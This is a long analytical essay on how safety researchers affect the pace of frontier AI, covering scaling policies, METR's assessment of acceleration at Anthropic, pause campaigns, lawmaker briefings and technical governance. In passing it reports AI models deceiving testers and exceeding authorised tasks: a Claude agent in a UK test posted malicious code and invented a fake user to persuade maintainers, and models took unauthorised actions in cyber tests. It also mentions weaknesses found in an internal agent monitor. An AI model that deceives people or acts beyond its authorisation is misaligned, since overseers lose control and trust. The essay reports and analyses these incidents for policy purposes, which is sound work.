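METR developed the first version of such a policy in early 2023, with advice from Paul Christiano and others, and called it a responsible scaling policy. Companies then wrote their own. By February 2025, up to 20 had signed commitments from the AI summit in Seoul, which required each company to set capability thresholds and match them with security and safety measures.

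Painter likes the if-then form because people can accept it without agreeing on how fast AI will advance. Anyone who thinks dangerous capabilities are far away should expect the policy to impose no burden. He has also seen companies hire more people for safety and security because of these policies, as leaders realise that their next model could one day have to wait for this work.

Writing the commitments is harder. Companies ask METR whether a test measures any added risk, since a model that helps someone make a weapon matters less if a Google search would have helped them as much. They also want to know exactly which tests should represent each threshold. Strong security also takes a lot of work. One person told Painter that to meet the proposed requirements, a company of 30 people might have to stop its research and put everyone on security.

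Good tests also stop being useful quickly. METR built a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench and had human experts spend eight hours on them. Models did roughly as well as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter concluded that companies would soon find it hard to argue that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous. They would have to argue that their controls work, and perhaps use other triggers, such as incident reports or how much their own researchers rely on AI. In November 2026, his colleagues Kinniment, Shetty and others reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure.

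The most awkward case is a company that reaches its threshold when others already have equally dangerous models. The original proposal allowed such a company to continue if it believed that stopping would make things worse, but required it to tell the authorities that the risk was intolerable and push for government intervention. Painter thought policies needed to spell out these duties much more clearly. The exception is reasonable for a single company, but if every company can invoke it because of the others, none of them has to stop.

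Anthropic's current policy handles the problem by separating the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

### What outside evaluators can see

A company that writes its own thresholds is also the only judge of whether it has reached them, unless outsiders can check. Anthropic gave METR access in stages. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared unredacted drafts of the report. METR (2026) then reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Among other objections, METR noted that a survey of how people used the model had too small a sample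 to show much about the overall risk.

In September 2026, as Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic gave the team's six members equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong and hold no equity in the company. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

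The change did not apply to all of METR's work at once. Five days later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) still followed the old terms. The reviewers had seen only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected live systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

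### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's most extensive investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, starting two months before Anthropic announced the new access. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

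METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup had been close to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, this number had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more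 closely to benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling each researcher's output, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on both compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of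 labour, so researchers have to get four to nine times as much done. Because ideas also become harder to find, Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten, with great uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve.

Readers cannot check METR's central judgement because Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. That is a real concern for anyone who wants slower frontier development, since rivals could use published methods that work. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

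Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of the METR team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. So far, employee-like access has let outsiders see much more than they can publish, while the company decides what the public sees and can end a line of inquiry. I would trust the estimate more than one from Anthropic alone, but its credibility still depends largely on METR's reputation.

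Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would get the evidence to lawmakers without necessarily giving it to competitors.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost. Anthropic said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to that. The second is observing or expecting two years' worth of normal progress in a single year. This counts only if AI is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling and progress seems likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

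In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but still by less than a factor of two. It was less sure in its private report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

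METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra read the November assessment and thought Anthropic had crossed it by then. The threshold was exactly two and the error range ran from 1.3 to 3, so measurement alone could not determine whether it had been crossed.

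On 2 November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had done so, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say which models or how much acceleration it expected. Considering expectations makes sense because benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof acts late. But relying on expectations also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

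Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for threats from insiders (including AI systems), strengthen security research and test alignment more systematically. These measures could make fast development safer, but none sets a limit on its speed.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next Claude model from November to January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). It also said it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Amodei said the company wanted to improve security and alignment and was not responding to a specific incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

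### Delaying a release and slowing development

Some coverage of this announcement described a delay in release rather than in training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that the company had paused general release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also presented it as a delayed release. A company could delay both training and release, but only the delay in training directly postpones the next advance in capabilities.

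Results from OpenAI's internal evaluators led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

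OpenAI kept developing models. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. These requirements protect customers from models that fail the tests and may reduce the commercial reward for cutting corners.

Anthropic's delay slows the pace itself, but not by much. If the company would otherwise make two years' worth of normal progress in the coming year, stopping all progress for six weeks would reduce that to about 1.8 years' worth. The actual loss would be smaller, because staff can keep improving algorithms and running experiments before pretraining starts.

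Anthropic's shares rose on the news. This is mild evidence against Alaga and Schuett's worry that investors might discourage companies from committing to pauses, at least when the delay is short and the company chooses it.

### Evaluation compared with technical safety research

Evaluators need much of the same knowledge as alignment researchers, including how to get a model to show what it can do and how to notice when it behaves differently because it is being tested. Evaluation results are easier for outsiders to understand. The Associated Press reported METR's estimate the day it came out (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). New interpretability methods rarely get that kind of attention, but other researchers can usually try them for themselves, while they cannot check METR's estimate the same way because the evidence is redacted.

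The effect on pace is much harder to see. Three days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic said it might be about to meet its threshold. Five days after publication, it declared the threshold met, and later that month it delayed a training run. METR may have influenced these decisions, since Anthropic had to read the assessment to redact it, but Anthropic may already have been moving toward them.

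METR's team spent about 27 person-weeks on the assessment. If Anthropic's delay gave a field of 1,000 safety researchers six more weeks, it added 6,000 person-weeks of research time, so METR only had to raise the chance of the delay by about half a percentage point to break even on the research time it gave up. This assumes that the delay slowed the whole frontier. If Anthropic's rivals made up some of the difference, METR would have needed to raise the chance by more.

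Evaluation can also speed up AI development, because a developer whose model passes has a reason to release it. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that tests could create a false sense of security. A missed danger is especially harmful if people have come to treat a pass as permission to continue.

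## From 2023: researchers as public advocates

Evaluators report their findings mainly to the companies whose models they test. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, other researchers appealed to the public. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

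### The pause letter and PauseAI

FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. The request was narrow, according to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Companies could keep selling their existing models, and most AI research could continue. FLI suggested defining "more powerful" by the amount of computation in a training run. It hoped the companies would use the six months to agree on safer ways to proceed. It also wanted government oversight, but accepted that this would take longer.

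When the letter came out, Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. People had maliciously added some false names before FLI was ready to publish. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) put the total a year later at more than 30,000.

The pause never happened. Six months after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), complained in its *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) that companies acknowledged the possible need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" they might slow down. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said the main goal had been to let people voice their fears without ridicule, according to AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the "pause" letter*. The letter may well have achieved that, but he said so after the companies had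 ignored its request.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, did not sign the letter. He wrote in Time magazine that its demands were too modest and that governments should shut down frontier development altogether.

In May 2023, Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause through protests and lobbying. Few safety researchers joined the protests. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported.

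### MIRI turns to communication and policy

MIRI, one of the first organisations to work on alignment, decided in 2023 to prioritise policy and communication over research. Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, gave two reasons. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It also thought government action had become more likely, because policymakers had been discussing the danger more often and more sensibly since the release of ChatGPT.

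MIRI could reach this decision even if it thought an international halt was unlikely, as long as it thought its staff could improve the chances of a halt more than the chances of solving alignment. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, also believed that people should find ways to become more capable before attempting alignment.

In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that MIRI's new objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By the end of 2024, MIRI was doing much less alignment research and had set up a communications team and a technical governance team, which later drafted the 2025 international agreement. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

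One commenter on Bourgon's post predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. Discouraging them would do little harm if MIRI is right that alignment research has almost no chance of succeeding in time. But if the chance is substantial, an organisation with MIRI's reputation could do real harm by telling talented people not to try.

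### Briefing lawmakers

The non-profit ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligence, began approaching British lawmakers in late 2024 without any contacts in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 of them to lawmakers in person and the rest to their staff. She describes the campaign in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

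ControlAI asked each lawmaker to sign a short statement. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. More than 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026. By 5 May, 125 had signed, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*

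The statement does not mention a pause or a ban. ControlAI raised the case for prohibiting superintelligence in later conversations, and some MPs then called for a prohibition in debates and articles. The 125 signatures show support for regulation, but probably fewer of the signatories would vote for a halt. ControlAI's Canadian statement goes further and calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, with checks on compliance, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

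Getting the first ten British supporters was the hardest part. Staff and MPs who saw a draft told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". She kept the word because leading experts describe the risk that way. Once 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, they began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to get.

### What technical knowledge adds

ControlAI's statement relies on scientists' standing from its first line. A backbencher who signs it need only agree that the experts' warning deserves a response, without claiming any expertise.

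Technical people can also correct misunderstandings. García Martínez found that lawmakers were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs a model to deceive its users or resist being shut down. Someone who has trained models can explain how such behaviour arises and answer follow-up questions. Researchers sometimes tell her that their training makes them unsuited to talking to politicians, but she disagrees because colleagues with research experience do it well. However, she is an economist, so her record suggests that much of this work doesn't require a technical background.

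Demonstrations let officials see a problem for themselves. CivAI, another non-profit, builds software that shows them what current models can do, such as writing a fraudulent email aimed at a particular person. Real incidents can do the same. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The institute's researchers had to establish what the models had done before anyone could describe the incidents to politicians.

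### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a second appeal, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, as well as Prince Harry. By June 2026, FLI listed 134,015 signatures.

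Supporting this statement is easier in one respect than supporting the 2023 letter, because nobody has built a superintelligence and a signatory doesn't have to oppose any existing product. But the statement doesn't specify which training runs would have to stop, so a company could sincerely agree with it and still start its next run.

The condition for lifting the prohibition would give researchers a lot of power. Someone would have to decide which scientists count, how many must agree and what evidence they should ask for. If the test is consensus, a modest number of dissenters could prolong the prohibition for years. FLI may consider that an advantage, but people who want the benefits of AI soon have good reason to ask for clearer terms.

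### Christiano and Hinton in Toronto

From 9 to 11 November 2026, Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto, hosted by Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible. According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

Christiano opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He hoped the true figure was lower because governments would step in.

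He supported the warning with a test by the UK institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project. When the project's maintainers got in the way, the agent invented another user to persuade them that the code was reasonable. He also thought AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if AI research went the same way. Scott (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, adds that Christiano called machine learning messier than mathematics and more limited by compute, which are reasons to expect slower progress in machine learning.

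A week later, Christiano said in a podcast interview that he wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which he thought would take months at least, and possibly 6 to 12. Otherwise, a rival could steal the methods and race ahead when the companies later slowed down for safety. He admitted that few people shared this view, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

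The press coverage overstated Christiano's claim. He had told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, but the line under Wells's headline said that AI "will probably kill most of us". The most likely of many possible causes can still have a probability well below half, and Christiano's estimate of the overall risk depended on how fast AI development went. Shah had worried about this kind of distortion in 2022, and it happened here even though Christiano was one of the best-qualified people in the field and Wells quoted him at length.

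### What the numbers measure

Signing a letter takes little effort, and people may sign without fully agreeing. FLI acknowledged that some signatories of the 2023 letter had done so. Polls include people who would never sign anything, but what their answers show depends on the wording of the question. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Someone could give that answer and still want AI to advance faster.

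Speeches and bills commit a politician more, but may still change nothing. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. In March 2026, Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May.

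Lgonza and a co-writer compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. They disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. The table shows how many lawmakers four of the campaigns recruited per staff-year spent on Parliament, calculated from the pair's figures.

| Campaign | Lawmakers | Duration | Parliamentary staff | Lawmakers per staff-year |
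|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

By this measure, ControlAI did well but was not clearly ahead of Zero Hour. ControlAI recruited roughly 47 MPs in 16 months, while the People's Pledge recruited 87 in a year. ControlAI's total also includes about 46 members of the House of Lords and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The People's Pledge had the advantages of well-connected leaders and a cause that most of the public already supported, whereas few British politicians had thought about superintelligence.

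The Big Ask recruited the fewest lawmakers per staff-year, even though they only had to sign a parliamentary motion. Parliament still passed the law the campaign had asked for, the Climate Change Act of 2008. The speed of recruitment is therefore weak evidence of whether a law will follow.

### What did the campaigns cause?

About half of the lawmakers who had not already supported ControlAI signed after a meeting. This figure may overstate the effect of the meetings, since lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation. García Martínez also credits events outside the campaign, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress.

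A campaign could measure its effect better by choosing at random which lawmakers to approach first. If 12% of the first group had signed after six months, compared with 4% of those still waiting, the approach would have raised the share who signed by about eight percentage points. But if supporters recruit their colleagues, as García Martínez reports, some of the 4% would also have signed because of the campaign, and its true effect would be larger.

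Experiments on messages are easier, because researchers can show an article to one random group and something unrelated to another, then ask both the same questions. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that studies how to communicate the danger, measured readers' responses to several pieces, including Yudkowsky's article in Time. One of its members, commenting on Bourgon's post, called the results for that article "actually pretty good". A survey can show whether an article changed people's answers, but not whether those people will vote differently a year later.

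The pauses that companies made in 2026 had more immediate causes than public argument. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, its first training pause over safety. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this followed the Hugging Face break-in, and that an internal policy had already committed the company to pausing once a model reached a certain threshold. Anthropic also paused some work after incidents of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Years of public argument may have made such policies easier to adopt, or made leaders readier to act when something went wrong, but nobody can observe how the companies would have behaved without it.

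### Persuading insiders or building a movement

Most safety advocates have worked through jobs in companies, governments and think tanks. They have made gains, but some did not last. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to disclose more about their models, but the Trump administration rescinded it. Supporters of a mass movement argue that politicians will drop such measures again unless voters care about them.

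Industry also has far better access to ministers. Lgonza's post counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Most lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement are backbenchers, who can ask questions and propose amendments but do not decide government policy.

Opponents of a mass movement fear losing control of the message. The writer Anton Leicht expects simplistic ideas to capture the movement and lead to unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, thinks that people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He cites the dispute over how much water data centres use as an example of the two sides failing to agree on facts. Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements, replies that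 technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. PauseAI US accepts people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposals, so its request stays consistent even when their reasons differ.

A movement can also polarise the issue. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, says this happened to climate change in the United States and that AI campaigners have to avoid it "at all costs". A group that recruits from a single party can also shrink when that party loses an election. Britain's Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the Conservatives' defeat in 2024. ControlAI recruits from all parties, and García Martínez says a lawmaker's background affects a meeting more than their party does.

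Radical activists may help or harm the rest of their movement. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a Stop AI activist, and both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Rogers's group found that Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, and that more moderate groups then won policy changes.

The two approaches can also work together. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, which directly produced an estimated 5 to 10 signatures, or one per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. A briefing is far more likely to produce a signature than an email is, but the emails cost ControlAI little and may have made some MPs willing to meet.

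Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, but that campaign took 20 years to win its first major law.

### Neutrality and agreement

People may trust a researcher's technical results less if the researcher campaigns for a pause. This matters most for evaluators, because companies could dismiss an alarming test result as the work of someone who already wanted to stop them. Christiano's position is especially complicated because he advises the US government centre that tests AI models, runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He said in the podcast that he was speaking as a private citizen, but newspapers put his OpenAI role in their headlines, and that role is part of why people listened.

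Researchers who think a danger is serious but say so only among themselves can also mislead politicians, who may reasonably conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Christiano's warnings were awkward for OpenAI, which makes them harder to dismiss as marketing. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano asked the public to judge OpenAI and other developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can check.

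Campaigns can make experts look more united than they are. Amodei signed the 2023 statement that called reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority, but he considers a pause undesirable. ControlAI's statement paraphrases the 2023 one, and quoting only the warning could lead a lawmaker to think that company leaders want to stop AI development. Advocates can avoid this by saying which experts support the policy they propose and which agree only about the risk.

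People who disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts can still agree on some policies. In November 2026, Ege Erdil estimated about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI research would accelerate enough to produce systems more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. They nevertheless agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

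### Advocacy compared with technical research

Advocates can easily count their reach. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices (Andrea 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*). Outsiders can also check a published list of supporters more quickly than they can judge an alignment paper. But advocates can rarely show that a law or a pause depended on their work.

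ControlAI's three parliamentary staff spent about four person-years on the British campaign. In the earlier hypothetical field of 1,000 equally productive researchers, the campaign would break even if it raised the chance of a 12-month slowdown by 0.4 percentage points. Counting all 9 to 15 ControlAI employees over the same period raises the break-even point to between 1.2 and 2 percentage points. Either increase would be a lot to expect from Britain alone, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. The campaign may be worth more as a model for other countries.

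The calculation also assumes that every campaigner would otherwise have done safety research. An economist who briefs lawmakers gives up no alignment research, so less research is lost than the calculation implies. A technical researcher deciding whether to join should ask what they would add to a team that already has good communicators. They are most likely to help when a lawmaker with a computing background asks hard questions, or when the public wants to hear from someone who has built these systems.

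## From 2024: technical advisers in government and think tanks

Once lawmakers agree that AI needs rules, technical advisers in governments, think tanks and companies help write rules that achieve what the lawmakers want. Most of this work concerns AI policy in general, and only some of it relates to how fast frontier AI advances.

### Two cases that turned on a technical detail

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of AI chips above a performance threshold. Within months, Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, released a new one for Chinese customers. It had the same underlying design, with one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold, according to *Technical governance*, a 2026 review by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

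The specification was the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The rule covered a chip only if it calculated fast enough and could transfer at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The A800, made for China, calculated just as fast but transferred only 400 gigabytes a second, so each transfer took 1.5 times as long. If transfers had taken up a tenth of a training run, the whole run would take about 5% longer. An adviser checking a draft threshold looks for the change that would get a product under it with the least loss of performance, and here the loss was very small. A year later, the government removed transfer speed from the test.

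A lack of political support never kept these gaps open. In January 2026, when the original rules were more than three years old, the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close another gap, which let companies use the restricted chips remotely through cloud services.

The other case is an anecdote from around 2024. An influential policymaker did not know that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, takes a small fraction of the compute used to train the model originally. After learning this, the policymaker apparently came to favour restricting the public release of some models' weights. The story is second-hand and the policymaker is unnamed, so it is weak evidence of how often a single fact changes anyone's mind.

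The cost of removing a model's safety training could affect whether lawmakers restrict the release of its weights. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a model and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. If removing the refusals cost another $100 million, few people could do it, but if it cost $100,000, anyone with the weights and that much money could. But a restriction would hinder outside researchers, who use public weights to study how models work. Engineers can reduce this harm by building platforms where researchers experiment on a model without getting a copy of it. Lawmakers may find a restriction easier to accept once such a platform exists.

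### From an idea to a working rule

Advisers can join at any stage. At the start, they propose measures that fit the way companies build and use AI. They then check whether anyone could carry them out.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's marked-up copy of OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, is an example of a feasibility check. The institute noted that one of the main requirements would work only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government centre that tests AI models, could keep up with every frontier release. If five companies each released a model every two months, CAISI would have 30 to test each year. A team that needed six weeks per model could test eight or nine a year, so the centre would need four teams to keep up. The institute also questioned OpenAI's assumption that a new industry of private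 assessors would do the testing. It thought the government might do the job faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier companies.

Next, someone has to define what the rule covers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the definition in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including the initial training and any later "substantial modification" of the model. Suppose a small company downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and fine-tunes it with a thousandth as many. The company may have made a frontier model, since the original run counts, or its modification may be too small to count, in which case it has no obligations under the bill. Lawyers can spot the ambiguity, but choosing between the readings requires knowing how much a little fine-tuning can change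 what a model does.

The last stage is enforcement. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to publish safety frameworks, and officials need to be able to tell a serious framework from an empty one. A year after the law passed, Ziosi and twelve co-authors wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026) about how the state should implement it. They expected California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

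### The 2024 argument for technical talent

*Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024), a position paper by Reuel, Soder and colleagues, compared what governments had promised with what anyone knew how to do. It argued that implementing existing proposals requires targeted machine learning research, and that technical researchers and policymakers need to work together more closely.

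Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools". Reuel and colleagues asked how to measure whether an evaluation was thorough, how to account for a model having seen the test questions during training, and what access outside testers would need.

They had similar questions about President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, which required companies to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They wanted to know whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and what counts towards the total. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the training run and 4 × 10²⁵ on generating training data with another model, the model being trained is over the threshold only if both count.

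A month later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed more than 100 research questions of this kind. The gaps are evident in the legal texts, which rely on methods that did not exist. The case for hiring technical advisers is less direct, because an official with a machine learning degree can recognise that a test is missing, but someone still has to invent it, and that person may be more useful in a laboratory.

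Reuel and colleagues also warned that governments may apply technical fixes to social problems and bypass democratic debate. They added that complicated rules are harder for the public to scrutinise and easier for lobbyists to shape, and that advisers who move between companies and regulators may bring the industry's assumptions with them, even without intending to favour it. This last risk is a particular concern for rules on the pace of frontier development, because the people who understand that development best have mostly learned about it at the companies the rules would slow.

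### Posts and ways in

| Post | Typical work | What usually helps or is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of a member or committee of Congress | Briefing members and drafting bills, often on several subjects | US citizenship, living in Washington and broadly sharing the member's politics |
| Standards bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Writing technical standards and benchmarks | US citizenship for most posts, and patience with bureaucracy |
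| Export control offices, such as the US Bureau of Industry and Security | Writing and enforcing rules on chips | The same, plus knowledge of hardware |
| National AI institutes, such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Testing models and advising ministers or agencies | Machine learning and experimental skills |
| Think tanks | Developing proposals and briefing officials | Clear writing; often no citizenship requirement |
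| Policy teams at AI companies | Writing safety policies and responding to regulators | Deep knowledge of AI and a willingness to disagree with colleagues |

Advisers need less technical expertise than many researchers assume. A think tank may be glad to hire someone with a computer science degree and a couple of courses in AI. 80,000 Hours reports that people in Washington often value credentials that their holders consider modest.

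It recommends fellowships and internships as some of the best ways into this work. It also suggests that one substantial, widely read analysis of a subject such as chips or information security can quickly give someone credibility, even without a long CV. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, runs a governance course that takes six days full time.

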